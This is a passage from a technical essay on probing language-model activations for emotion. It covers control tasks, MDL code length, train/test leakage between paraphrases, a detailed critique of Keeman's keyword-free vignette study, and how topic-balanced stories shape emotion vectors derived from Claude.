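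Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose one. Imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender has to transmit the $n$ labels in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

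$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples and $t_S=n$. If a probe can learn a rule from a few examples, the code is short. Arbitrary word labels need a long code, because the probe has to see each word before it can predict the word's label.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a network that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

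| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control task | Code length, real tags | Code length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the embeddings, the control task has the higher accuracy, so selectivity is negative. This is probably due to the lack of ambiguity that Pimentel and colleagues criticize. An embedding identifies the word but not its context, which is enough for the control task but not for telling "love" the noun from "love" the verb. Code length still clearly distinguishes the two tasks. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy on the embeddings gave the wrong result eight times, and code length never did.

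### Control accuracy also depends on the activations

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that activations can't encode random labels, so only the probe can learn them. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this by running the same control task on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random parameters. They used two ordinary probes and a prompting method, which trains a prefix of artificial tokens so that the model itself outputs the tag.

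| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| Neural network probe | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 74.5% | 7.7% |

Control accuracy differs between the two columns because it depends on the model as well as the probe. The probe has to identify each word from its activation, which is evidently easier in the trained model.

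This makes selectivity hard to compare between layers. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the linear probe was more selective on ELMo's second layer (31.4) than on its first (26.0), but only because control accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. Real accuracy also fell slightly, from 97.2% to 96.6%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity. This is plausible, but the result doesn't show that the second layer has more information about grammar. Likewise, an emotion probe's selectivity could peak at a middle layer because topics or particular texts are harder to recognize there.

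### Recent uses

Researchers still use control tasks in Hewitt and Liang's form. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, gave each word in six languages a fixed random tag and found positive selectivity at every layer in every language except Igbo.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, which studies success at different points in a model's written reasoning, gives each position one random label. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing the position. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the random labels averaged an AUROC of 0.615, against 0.836 for probes trained on the real labels. Shuffling the real labels within each position gave 0.552. The fixed random labels show how well a probe can recognize positions, while the within-position shuffle shows how much position helps to predict success.

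Some papers use the term "control task" even when the random labels are not tied to a recurring unit, such as a word. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gives each benchmark question a fixed random answer from A to D. But if each question occurs only once, fixing its answer has no effect, because no test question also appears in training. The control is then an ordinary shuffle, and "selectivity" is accuracy minus chance.

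### Giving a topic a random emotion

Aduah and Meyer write that control tasks don't apply to sentence-level tasks, because the random labels belong to words. An emotion label usually belongs to a whole text, but researchers can attach random labels to any larger unit that appears in both the training and test data, such as a topic or an original text with several rewordings.

*Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, derives its emotion directions from 2,875 stories, five for each combination of 23 emotions and 25 topics. A researcher could use these stories for a topic version of the control by drawing one random emotion for each topic and giving it to all 115 stories on that topic. With a random train-test split, a probe that scored well above the chance level of about 4% would have to be recognizing topics.

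A high control score would not be a problem here. Every topic has equally many stories for each real emotion, so knowing the topic doesn't help predict the emotion. Subtracting the control score would penalize the probe for recognizing topics, which couldn't have raised its real score. The control matters more when topic and emotion are correlated, or when all versions of a text have the same emotion.

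### One hundred texts in four wordings

Suppose a researcher has 100 original texts, ten for each of ten emotions, and each exists in four wordings. A random 80/20 split puts 320 of the 400 texts in training and 80 in the test set. A test text has no sibling in training only if its three other wordings also landed in the test set, which has a probability of

$$\frac{79}{399}\times\frac{78}{398}\times\frac{77}{397}\approx 0.0075$$

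So on average, more than 99% of the 80 test texts have at least one sibling in the training set.

For the control task, the researcher shuffles the ten emotions among the 100 originals and gives all four wordings of an original the same new label. Imagine a probe that detects nothing about emotion but can recognize siblings. If a test text has siblings in training, the probe recognizes them with probability $r$ and copies their label; otherwise it guesses. Its expected accuracy is about

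$$0.9925\,r+\frac{1-0.9925\,r}{10}$$

The same formula gives its accuracy on the real emotions, since siblings share those too.

| Labels | $r=0$ | $r=0.7$ | $r=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emotions | 10% | 73% | 99% |
| One random emotion per original | 10% | 73% | 99% |
| Shuffled text by text | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The text-by-text shuffle hides the leak completely. It gives siblings unrelated labels, so a sibling's label matches the test text's label only 9.8% of the time (39/399). The researcher would see chance-level accuracy with shuffled labels and 73% or 99% with the real ones, and could easily conclude that the probe had found emotion.

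A linear probe is flexible enough to memorize a random label for each text because each activation contains thousands of numbers, and rewordings of the same text are likely to have similar activations. Pimentel and colleagues defend memorization on the grounds that knowing "table" is a noun is part of knowing English. That defense doesn't apply here, because remembering that a particular story has the label "fear" is not part of recognizing fear.

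Medical researchers have found the same leak in real data. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, trained classifiers to detect Parkinson's disease from voice recordings of 22 people, half of them patients, with at least 100 recordings each. They shuffled the diagnoses among people, so that all of a person's recordings had the same label, and split the recordings at random into training and test sets. Over 1,000 shuffles, the AUROC centered on 0.95. The score with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled scores, so it gave no evidence that the classifier had learned anything about the disease. For a task that involved tapping on a phone, the real score was in the tail of the shuffled scores, which suggests that the classifier had learned some sign of the disease as well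 as people's identities.

Near-copies in the data can produce a high score even when there is no difference to find. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control in which probes had to tell apart two models trained on random portions of unrelated data. The AUROC was close to 1 because near-identical activations were in both the training and test folds.

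A high control score shows that a probe could exploit siblings, but it doesn't show that the real probe did. A probe that read emotion perfectly would score 100% on the real labels, and the same kind of probe could still score 99% on the control. Selectivity would then be only one point, which would reveal almost nothing about how well the probe reads emotion. To find out whether siblings raised the real score, the researcher has to keep them on the same side of the split and retrain the probe.

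The effect of keeping related texts on the same side of the train/test split varies widely between probes. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested detectors of false answers to questions about scientists, comparing a random split with one that kept all questions about a person together. Keeping them together lowered the AUROC of one neural network probe from 0.904 to 0.765, but that of another method on the same model only from 0.917 to 0.908. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used probes to detect errors in variants of the same problems. Keeping the variants together changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003 in any of five models.

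## Clinical vignettes without emotion words

A probe trained on sentences like "I was furious" could score well by detecting the word "furious". Neither shuffling the labels nor keeping paraphrases together rules out this keyword confound.

In *Whether, Not Which* (March 2026), the clinical psychologist Keeman tried to remove the confound with short stories that convey an emotion without naming it. One grief story describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, a photo and a small urn. Keeman ran the stories through six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

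### Two sets of texts

Set A has 80 texts with explicit emotion words, ten for each of eight emotions: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. They come from crowd-enVENT, a corpus in which crowdworkers described events that had made them feel a particular emotion. Set B has 96 vignettes that Keeman wrote without emotion words, sentiment phrases or descriptions of inner states. Each emotion has three topics, with four vignettes per topic. Another 96 vignettes on the same topics have no emotional content and serve as neutral controls.

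Keeman checked Set B against a list of 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions, and most vignettes contained none of the words. The lists had no category for admiration or vigilance, so the check was weaker for those two.

Keeman writes that every earlier study used texts with explicit emotion words, which is an overstatement. Tak and colleagues, whose study Keeman set out to replicate, also took their texts from crowd-enVENT, and one of their examples of fear, "A housemate came at me with a knife", contains no emotion word. Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2023), who built the corpus, point out in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* that people can communicate emotions by referring to events alone. Readers of the corpus identify the writer's emotion only about half the time. Keeman chose texts with explicit emotion words for Set A, which made it easier than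 the corpus as a whole.

Keeman put each text into a prompt that gives two worked examples and then asks for the text's emotion, and took the activation at the colon after "Answer". The model's next output is the name of the emotion, so a probe may partly be detecting that upcoming word. Removing the worked examples made little difference to Llama-1B Instruct's score on the eight emotions, which went from 0.934 to 0.938.

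The table gives the AUROC of each probe at its best layer.

| Model | Emotional or neutral, Set B | Eight emotions, Set A | Eight emotions, Set B | Trained on A, tested on B | Trained on B, tested on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B Instruct | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama-1B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama-8B Instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
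| Llama-8B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma-9B Instruct | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma-9B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

### Emotional or neutral

In every model, the probes separated emotional from neutral vignettes almost perfectly by layer 3 to 6. Both groups cover the same topics, so broad topic can't explain the separation.

The probe could be detecting vividness instead of emotion, because the emotional vignettes are richer narratives than the neutral ones. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 detailed stories without emotional content, about subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and morning markets, and scored them with the probe from Llama-1B Instruct. Their average predicted probability of being emotional was 0.04, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. A description of a salt flat scored highest, at 0.34.

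So vivid detail alone doesn't trigger the probe, at least in the smallest instruction-tuned model. But the 24 stories also lack human stakes, relationships between people, urgency and danger. A probe that responded whenever something important happened to someone would give them low scores too. Whether that differs from detecting emotion is partly a matter of definition, but it could be tested with high-stakes texts written in a flat tone, such as a court's summary of a fraud.

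Keeman also argues from how the scores change across layers. The 24 stories averaged 0.32 at layer 0, which Keeman attributes to vocabulary, and Keeman takes the later fall to 0.04 as evidence that the model works out the meaning. But the colon's embedding at layer 0 is the same for every text, so every story should get the same score there. Some scored above 0.5 and others well below it. The activations must therefore already include information from other tokens, and the 0.32 can't be read as a score for vocabulary alone.

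The success of the emotional-or-neutral probes in early layers is ambiguous for a similar reason. Keeman interprets it as a sign of a robust mechanism that detects emotional significance before the model identifies the emotion. But a probe that relied on telltale vocabulary would also succeed early, because a few layers of attention are enough to bring information about individual words to the last token.

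### Eight emotions

On the eight emotions, the probes scored 0.999 to 1.000 on Set A and 0.933 to 0.989 on Set B. Keeman compares the Set B scores with 12.5%, which is the chance level for accuracy, but the chance level for AUROC is 0.5.

The difference affects how impressive the lowest score is. If a probe ranks all 96 vignettes by how strongly they indicate grief, an AUROC of 0.933 means that, on average, between five and six of the 84 non-grief vignettes rank above a grief vignette. That is a good ranking, but the probe could still misclassify a fair number of vignettes.

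Keeman attributes the drop from Set A to Set B to the missing keywords, but the sets also differ in several other ways. Set A draws on a corpus of crowdworkers' first-person accounts of their own experiences, while Keeman wrote Set B in the third person, with emotional vignettes averaging about 116 words. A cleaner test would add an emotion word to a Set B vignette, change nothing else and measure how much the score rises.

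The drop is also Keeman's main evidence that models have two mechanisms, one that detects emotional significance without keywords and another that assigns a category partly by relying on them. But a single mechanism could produce the same pattern, because the eight-emotion task is harder. In each fold, the emotional-or-neutral probe trains on about 77 examples of each class, while the eight-emotion probe has only nine or ten per emotion. Keido Labs, Keeman's research group, lists an ongoing follow-up on whether the two tasks use perpendicular directions.

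### Interventions

Keeman looked for causal evidence with activation patching, which copies an activation from one text into the model's processing of another. All 17 patches from Set A into a Set B vignette with a different emotion succeeded at the best layer. When the emotions matched, at most seven of eight succeeded. Keeman concludes that the patch carries a general signal of emotional significance, which helps the model name the target's own emotion.

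This conclusion doesn't fit the paper's definition of success, which is a shift in the model's answer toward the *source* emotion. By that definition, 17 successes out of 17 would mean that the patch carried the specific emotion, the opposite of what Keeman concludes. The conclusion would make sense if success meant naming the target's emotion correctly. The numbers can't support a separation between detecting emotion and categorizing it until it is clear which measure produced them.

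Removing parts of the model gave a more useful result. When Keeman zeroed the attention output of layer 9 in Llama-1B Instruct, accuracy fell by 52.5% on Set A and 91.7% on Set B. Only one of the model's 16 attention layers was critical for Set A, meaning that removing it lowered accuracy by more than 20%, while 12 were critical for Set B. This suggests that a small model has to gather more context to classify the vignettes, which is evidence against the idea that each can be classified from a single word. Alternatively, the model may classify the vignettes with less confidence even when intact, so that any damage changes more of its answers. In the 8B and 9B models, no more than one attention layer was critical for either set.

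### From one set to the other

The transfer tests address the keyword confound most directly. A high score within Set B shows only that a probe can find emotion without keywords if it trains on texts without them. Probes in most earlier studies trained on ordinary emotional texts and may have learned only keywords. If so, a probe trained on Set A should score about 0.5, or chance, on Set B, which lacks the keywords. The six probes scored from 0.809 to 0.943. Elsewhere in the paper Keeman reports some of these scores as slightly lower, such as 0.904 instead of 0.925 for Llama-8B Instruct, but all the reported scores are far above chance.

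Transfer also controls for Set B having a single author, Keeman, whose writing habits could vary with the emotion. A probe trained and tested on Set B could use those habits. Crowdworkers wrote Set A, so the habits can't help a probe trained on one set and tested on the other, though they may have raised the scores within Set B.

No independent readers checked that the vignettes convey the intended emotions. Keeman offers the probe's near-perfect score in separating emotional from neutral vignettes as reassurance that the models represent them as emotionally significant. This reasoning is circular, because the vignettes were supposed to show what the probe detects.

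### Why training on the vignettes transfers better

Probes trained on Set B and tested on Set A scored 0.924 to 0.961, higher in every model than probes trained on Set A and tested on Set B. The difference is about 11 points for the two 1B models and 1.5 to 3.5 points for the larger ones. Keeman's explanation is that texts without keywords give a purer emotion signal, while a probe trained on Set A relies partly on words that Set B lacks.

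The asymmetry may have a simpler explanation, which is that one dataset is noisier than the other. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, studied the same kind of asymmetry in brain imaging, where researchers train a classifier on one set of recordings and test it on another. They simulated pairs of datasets with the same underlying pattern but different amounts of noise. Training on the noisier dataset and testing on the cleaner one gave better results than the reverse, by more than 10 percentage points when the noise levels were far enough apart.

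A short calculation shows why. Suppose that the mean activations for two emotions differ by a distance $\delta$, in the same direction in both sets. Individual texts scatter around the means with standard deviation $\sigma_A$ in Set A and $\sigma_B$ in Set B. A difference-of-means probe trained on $n$ texts in $d$ dimensions estimates the direction with some error, and its AUROC on the other set is approximately

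$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{train}\to\text{test}}=\Phi\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{\text{test}}\sqrt{\delta^2+c\,\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}}\right),\qquad c=\frac{4d}{n}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Noise in the training set appears only next to $\delta^2$, so its effect is diluted. Noise in the test set has its full effect. If Set B is noisier, training on B and testing on A therefore always gives the higher score. With $\delta=4$, $c=4$, $\sigma_A=1$ and $\sigma_B=2$, the AUROC is 0.977 from B to A and 0.897 from A to B, although the emotion direction is identical in both sets.

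Keeman's results fit this explanation. Within-set scores are lower for Set B, as expected of a noisier set. The asymmetry is also largest in the 1B models, where within-set scores are lowest.

But noise can't fully explain the results. In the calculation, a probe trained on the clean Set A does better on Set B (0.897) than a probe trained on Set B itself (0.841), because it estimates the same direction more accurately. In Keeman's data, however, probes trained on Set A scored 4.6 to 12.4 points lower on Set B than probes trained on Set B did, across all six models. So each set must also contain cues that the other lacks. In Set A these could be the keywords, as Keeman suggests, and in Set B they could be Keeman's style or recurring situations.

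Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck simulated a case closer to Keeman's explanation. When one dataset's informative features were a subset of the other's, training on the dataset with fewer informative features transferred better, even with equal noise. Set B's features could be such a subset if the vignettes provide only situational cues while Set A provides both situational cues and keywords. The simulations don't establish which explanation applies to Keeman's texts, and Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck warn against inferring a subset unless the noise levels are similar.

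### Topics in the training folds

The scores within Set B depend on how Keeman divided the vignettes into training and test texts. The paper describes five-fold stratified cross-validation, which gives each fold a similar mix of emotions, and doesn't mention holding out topics. Each emotion has 12 vignettes, so each fold contains two or three vignettes per emotion. Every vignette has three companions with the same emotion and topic, and at most two of them can be in its own fold. So unless Keeman took an extra step that the paper leaves out, every test vignette had at least one companion in the training set, with an average of 2.6.

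How much this matters depends on whether the emotions share topics. If all eight had the same three topics, a probe that recognized only the topic would score 0.5. The paper's description leaves some doubt that they did. For grief, Keeman names bereavement, the destruction of a career and the end of a relationship, and it's hard to see how bereavement would work as a topic for ecstasy.

Using the same topics for every emotion would not fully solve the problem either. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, April 2026) does this in an enlarged set of vignettes, with topics such as financial betrayal. In one rage vignette, a man discovers his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. If other rage vignettes on this topic also involve relatives who steal savings, a probe can learn to connect stolen savings with rage. It could then do well on the eight emotions by learning 24 kinds of situation, one for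 each combination of emotion and topic.

The scores of 0.933 to 0.989 therefore don't rule out topic as an explanation. Keeman could run a stricter test on the existing vignettes by training on two of the topics for each emotion (64 vignettes), testing on the third (32 vignettes) and rotating the held-out topic. Transfer between the sets is a partial substitute, since the situations in Set A come from other people's lives. But both sets may well contain funerals for grief and betrayals for rage, so a probe could transfer by detecting events typical of each emotion.

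### Forty-eight tests with little power

Keeman tested the influence of topic without probes. If activations reflect emotion more than topic, the activations for two grief vignettes on different topics should be more similar than those for a grief vignette and a rage vignette on related topics. Keeman measured cosine similarity and ran a permutation test for each of the eight emotions in each of the six models.

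None of the 48 tests was significant at Keeman's threshold of 0.05 after correction for multiple testing. The lowest raw p-values were for grief, 0.004 in Gemma-9B base and 0.006 in Llama-8B Instruct. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass, multiplies the second-smallest of 48 p-values by 48/2, giving 0.144 for Llama-8B Instruct. The smallest p-value also becomes 0.144, because under this method a smaller p-value can't have a larger corrected value.

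Keeman finds it notable that grief stood out in two models from different families. If there were no real effects, 48 independent tests would produce two or more raw p-values below 0.01 about 8% of the time. Two such results for the same emotion would be less likely, but the tests aren't independent because all six models processed the same 12 grief vignettes. A chance similarity among those vignettes could show up in several models.

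The lack of significant results is weak evidence that topic dominates, because the tests had little statistical power. In Keeman's simulations, the tests had an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in cosine similarity only if it was at least 0.009. The observed differences were mostly between 0.001 and 0.005, and the tests would detect real differences of that size only about 20–40% of the time.

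These power figures aren't evidence for an effect, though. Keeman computed them by assuming that the true differences are as large as the observed ones, which always makes nonsignificant tests look underpowered, but the true differences could also be zero. Sensitivity must also vary between models, because the observed difference for grief in Llama-8B Instruct was 0.154, about 17 times the size the tests could supposedly detect, yet the raw p-value was only 0.006.

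Keeman estimates that an adequate test would need three times as many vignettes. If the smallest detectable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of vignettes, tripling them would lower it from 0.009 to about 0.005, the top of the observed range. Detecting a difference of 0.001 would require 81 times as many vignettes, or nearly 8,000. The enlarged set has 192, twice the original number, because Keeman added three topics and kept four vignettes per combination. By the same rule, its smallest detectable difference would be about 0.0064.

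Keeman acknowledges in the later paper that with three or fewer topics, researchers can't cleanly distinguish a representation of an emotion from one of a topic. Six topics would also give a probe more variety to train on when one is held out. The later paper describes the new vignettes and checks their wording but has no new probe results.

### Clusters by set

Keeman also measured whether the activations cluster by emotion or by set, using the silhouette score. For a text with average distance $a$ to the others in its group and average distance $b$ to the nearest other group, the score is

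$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A value near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means that they overlap.

In four of the six models, the texts clustered more by set (0.108 to 0.133) than by emotion (0.038 to 0.044). In Llama-8B Instruct and Gemma-9B base, they clustered more by emotion (0.091 and 0.089) than by set (0.066 and 0.072). Keeman describes these two models as organized primarily by emotion.

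All of these scores are low, so neither grouping describes the activations well. The comparison is also uneven, because with eight emotions each text has seven other groups that might happen to be close by, which tends to lower the score, while with two sets it has only one. Even so, the scores suggest that whatever distinguishes crowdworkers' accounts from Keeman's vignettes, such as length or narrative voice, affects the activations at least about as much as emotion does. This is compatible with the high probe scores because, as in the ten-emotion study, a probe can succeed even when emotion accounts for little of the variation.

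### Keywords and other words

Keeman concludes that the study falsifies keyword spotting, the hypothesis that emotion probes merely detect emotion words. Keeman is right about this narrow hypothesis, and the best evidence is the transfer from Set A to Set B. The results don't establish Keeman's wider claim that the detection of emotional significance is "not a byproduct of lexical statistics", because the emotional vignettes still differ from the neutral ones in their ordinary vocabulary.

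The checks in Keeman's later paper show how much. VADER, a sentiment tool that adds up ratings for words on a fixed list, gave the 192 emotional vignettes lower scores than the 192 neutral ones. Keeman reports this as a Mann–Whitney statistic, $U=11{,}500.5$, which counts the pairs in which the emotional vignette has the higher score. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives the AUROC:

$$\frac{11{,}500.5}{192\times192}\approx0.31$$

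Reversing the ranking changes this to 0.69, so a word list that nobody had fitted to these texts could separate emotional from neutral vignettes well above chance.

Keeman replies that the strongly rated words describe situations, such as "death", "wrong" and "approved", and that none of them names an emotion. VADER also rates amazement as more negative than rage, with median scores of −0.450 and +0.044. These points show that the vignettes don't leak emotion words, but they don't rule out that a probe uses vocabulary. A probe learns from labels, so it can use words whose sentiment doesn't match the emotion. If amazement vignettes reliably contain more negative words than rage vignettes, a probe can use that difference to tell them apart.

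Keeman also tested the vignettes with a transformer that other researchers had trained to classify emotions in Reddit comments. It identified the emotion in 82.5% of texts with emotion words but in only 5.2% of the emotional vignettes, where chance was 14.3%. The low score is weaker evidence than it seems that the wording reveals little about the emotion. The classifier gave the vignettes an average probability of just 0.439 of being emotional at all, so it may often have answered "neutral", and it had never trained on texts like these. The result shows that the vignettes are hard for a standard tool, but it doesn't show how well a classifier would do after training on their words.

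Keeman's study lacks a text-only baseline. Barenholtz's word-vector baseline scored about 0.85 on other stories without emotion words. The texts and emotions differ, so that score isn't directly comparable with Keeman's 0.93 on Set B, but it is high enough that word associations alone might explain Keeman's result. Ruling that out would require running a similar baseline on Set B.

The evidence that the probes don't rely on topic is weaker still. Keeman's emotional-or-neutral result is the best supported, because the neutral vignettes share the broad topics of the emotional ones. For the eight emotions, the training folds probably contained companions of every test vignette, and the separate topic tests were too insensitive to settle whether topic explains the results. Keeman has shown that probes can tell the vignettes apart without emotion words, but not whether they detect the emotion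 or the situations Keeman chose to convey it.

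## Claude's emotion vectors and stories on a hundred topics

Keeman used three topics per emotion, too few to separate an emotion from the situations that convey it. In a study published in April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues combined 171 emotions with 100 topics and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories for each combination, which gave 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. Most topics concern family, neighbors, school or work, such as "A neighbor's tree falls on their property". They instructed Claude to convey the emotion through behavior, body language, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms.

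The researchers then ran the stories through the same model, pooled the activations from the 50th token on, and took the difference of means for each emotion. They call the resulting directions emotion vectors. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

The researchers who studied Claude's emotion vectors read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the intended emotion was present, but gave no pass rate. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the design with new stories written by the same Claude model and hand-coded 300 of them. Of these, 298 clearly showed the intended emotion and none named it, though Hollowell was the only rater. Hollowell ran the stories through Google's Gemma 2 27B, so the results show how the method works on another model and don't describe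 Claude's own directions.

### Why the topic cancels

Let $h_{e,t,r}$ be the pooled activation of story $r$ on topic $t$ with emotion $e$. It can be split into

$$h_{e,t,r}=m+a_e+b_t+c_{e,t}+\varepsilon_{e,t,r}$$

where $m$ is common to all stories, $a_e$ comes from the emotion whatever the topic, and $b_t$ comes from the topic whatever the emotion. The interaction $c_{e,t}$ comes from the combination, such as a plot that Claude chose for this emotion on this topic. The last term covers chance differences between stories. Averaging over the 100 topics and 12 stories gives

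$$\bar h_e=m+a_e+\bar b+\bar c_e+\bar\varepsilon_e$$

Every emotion has the same topics in the same proportions, so $\bar b$ is the same for all of them. Subtracting the mean over emotions removes it, along with $m$:

$$v_e=(a_e-\bar a)+(\bar c_e-\bar c)+(\bar\varepsilon_e-\bar\varepsilon)$$

The topic term is exactly zero, however strongly topics affect the activations. In an unbalanced set it would be $\sum_t(p_{t\mid e}-p_t)\,b_t$, where $p_{t\mid e}$ is topic $t$'s share of the stories for emotion $e$ and $p_t$ is its average share over all emotions. If evictions made up 21% of the desperate stories but averaged 1% across all emotions, a fifth of the eviction term would remain in the "desperate" direction.

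The interaction doesn't cancel, because $\bar c_e$ can differ between emotions. How much of it survives depends on whether the same plot elements recur across topics. Take a simplified case with only anger and calm:

| Story element | Share of angry stories | Share of calm stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fallen tree, in every story on one topic | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| A hole in the roof, in 60% of angry stories on that topic only | 0.6% | 0% | 0.6 points |
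| Something torn or smashed, in 40% of angry stories on every topic | 40% | 0% | 40 points |

With 100 topics, the hole in the roof contributes very little to the direction, but the contribution of the smashed objects isn't reduced. Statisticians often define an interaction so that it averages to zero across topics for each emotion. The smashed objects would then count as part of $a_e$, but they would still contribute to the direction.

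In the sample stories in the paper's appendix, the plot changes with the emotion. One topic is finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. In the desperate story, a man whose rent check has bounced is pawning his belongings when he sees the ring. In the happy story, a man buys it back and takes the long way to work to enjoy the sunshine. In the guilty story, the man pawned the ring himself during a bachelor party in Las Vegas and has lied to his fiancée about it. A probe could tell these stories apart by the bounced check, the purchase and the lie. Some elements also recur across topics. The character rips or shatters something in three of the five sample stories for "angry", but nobody does in the five for "calm".

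Balance also doesn't make the direction perpendicular to the topics, so a new text's score still contains $b_t\cdot v_e$, which can be far from zero. Stories about evictions are presumably more desperate on average than stories about sharing a garden, so a text about an eviction may score higher on "desperate" before anyone in it reacts.

### Removing what varies in neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that things unrelated to emotion sometimes moved the scores. To reduce this, they had a model write neutral dialogues in which a person asks an AI assistant for facts, code, summaries or practical advice. The prompt banned all emotional content, including pleasantries. They then computed the principal components of the activations on these dialogues, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. If $u_i$ is the $i$-th component, with length one, and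 $\lambda_i$ is the variance along it, the cleaned direction is

$$v_e'=v_e-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(u_i\cdot v_e)\,u_i$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of components that satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}\ge 0.5$$

Since $v_e'\cdot u_i=0$ for each removed component, a difference between two texts along $u_i$ no longer affects any emotion score. If one component separates code from prose, for example, a text's position along that component can't change its "afraid" score.

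The 50% refers to variance in the neutral dialogues, so the step doesn't remove half of each emotion direction. In Hollowell's replication, the step removed 18% of the variance in the raw directions. It also brought their main axes slightly closer to human ratings of the emotion words, raising the correlation from 0.68 to 0.72 for pleasantness and from 0.62 to 0.67 for arousal.

The step can only remove things that vary in neutral dialogues. Nobody in those dialogues smashes a mug, attends a funeral or hides a lie from a fiancée, so no component can represent whether a story includes such an event. The step leaves the plots that go with each emotion largely untouched. It could also remove some real emotion signal, if that signal overlaps with a component. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the step reduced token-to-token fluctuations, but that their qualitative findings also hold for the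 raw directions.

### Unrelated documents

Sofroniew and colleagues next tested the directions on text that Claude had not written for the study. They ran them over large collections of documents and of conversations with AI assistants, and found that the highest-scoring passages illustrated the matching emotions. A direction that had overfit the stories, or that picked up a habit found only in Claude's fiction, would probably not have given these passages the highest scores.

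The check is useful because a probe can fail it, as one in the same paper did. To test whether the model keeps a lasting record of a speaker's emotion, the researchers trained a logistic regression on 15 emotions in five kinds of synthetic dialogue. On a held-out 10% of the data, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% across the five kinds, where chance is 6.7%. But on natural documents its scores were very low, and the passages it scored highest had little emotional content. The researchers suspect it had overfit to peculiarities of the training data, which the held-out dialogues would have shared because they came from the same prompts.

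The evidence for the story directions, however, consists of selected passages without an error rate. Hollowell reports some numbers for Gemma, based on 47,274 documents. Most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content. The scores peaked on contractions such as "don't", and a patent for a combustion engine ranked high for both emotions. For 90 of the 171 directions (53%), the highest-scoring token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens more often, 66% of the time. Hollowell still judged the top passages emotionally apt overall, even where the highest-scoring token was meaningless.

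Hollowell's data are also evidence that the directions detect more than the emotion's name. Only 148 of the 3,420 top documents contained the name, and the score peaked on it in nine of them. The data don't rule out that the directions detect related words or bodily symptoms. Sixteen fear-related directions shared many of their top passages, so the 320 places in their top-20 lists held only 72 different peaks. Hollowell describes the group as behaving like a single detector of racing hearts. This could be due to how Claude wrote fear, since the story prompt had asked for physical sensations.

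A more impressive-looking result from the same study says less about confounds. For every pair of emotions, Hollowell compared the cosine similarity of the two directions with the correlation between their scores on natural text. The two measures agreed at $r=0.907$, and still at 0.895 after Hollowell subtracted each document's average to remove the influence of its topic. But if $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between two scores is

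$$\mathrm{corr}(h\cdot v_i,\;h\cdot v_j)=\frac{v_i^\top\Sigma v_j}{\sqrt{(v_i^\top\Sigma v_i)(v_j^\top\Sigma v_j)}}$$

If activations varied equally in all directions, this would exactly equal the cosine similarity, whatever the directions represented. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the agreement isn't guaranteed. But directions representing typical plots could show much the same agreement.

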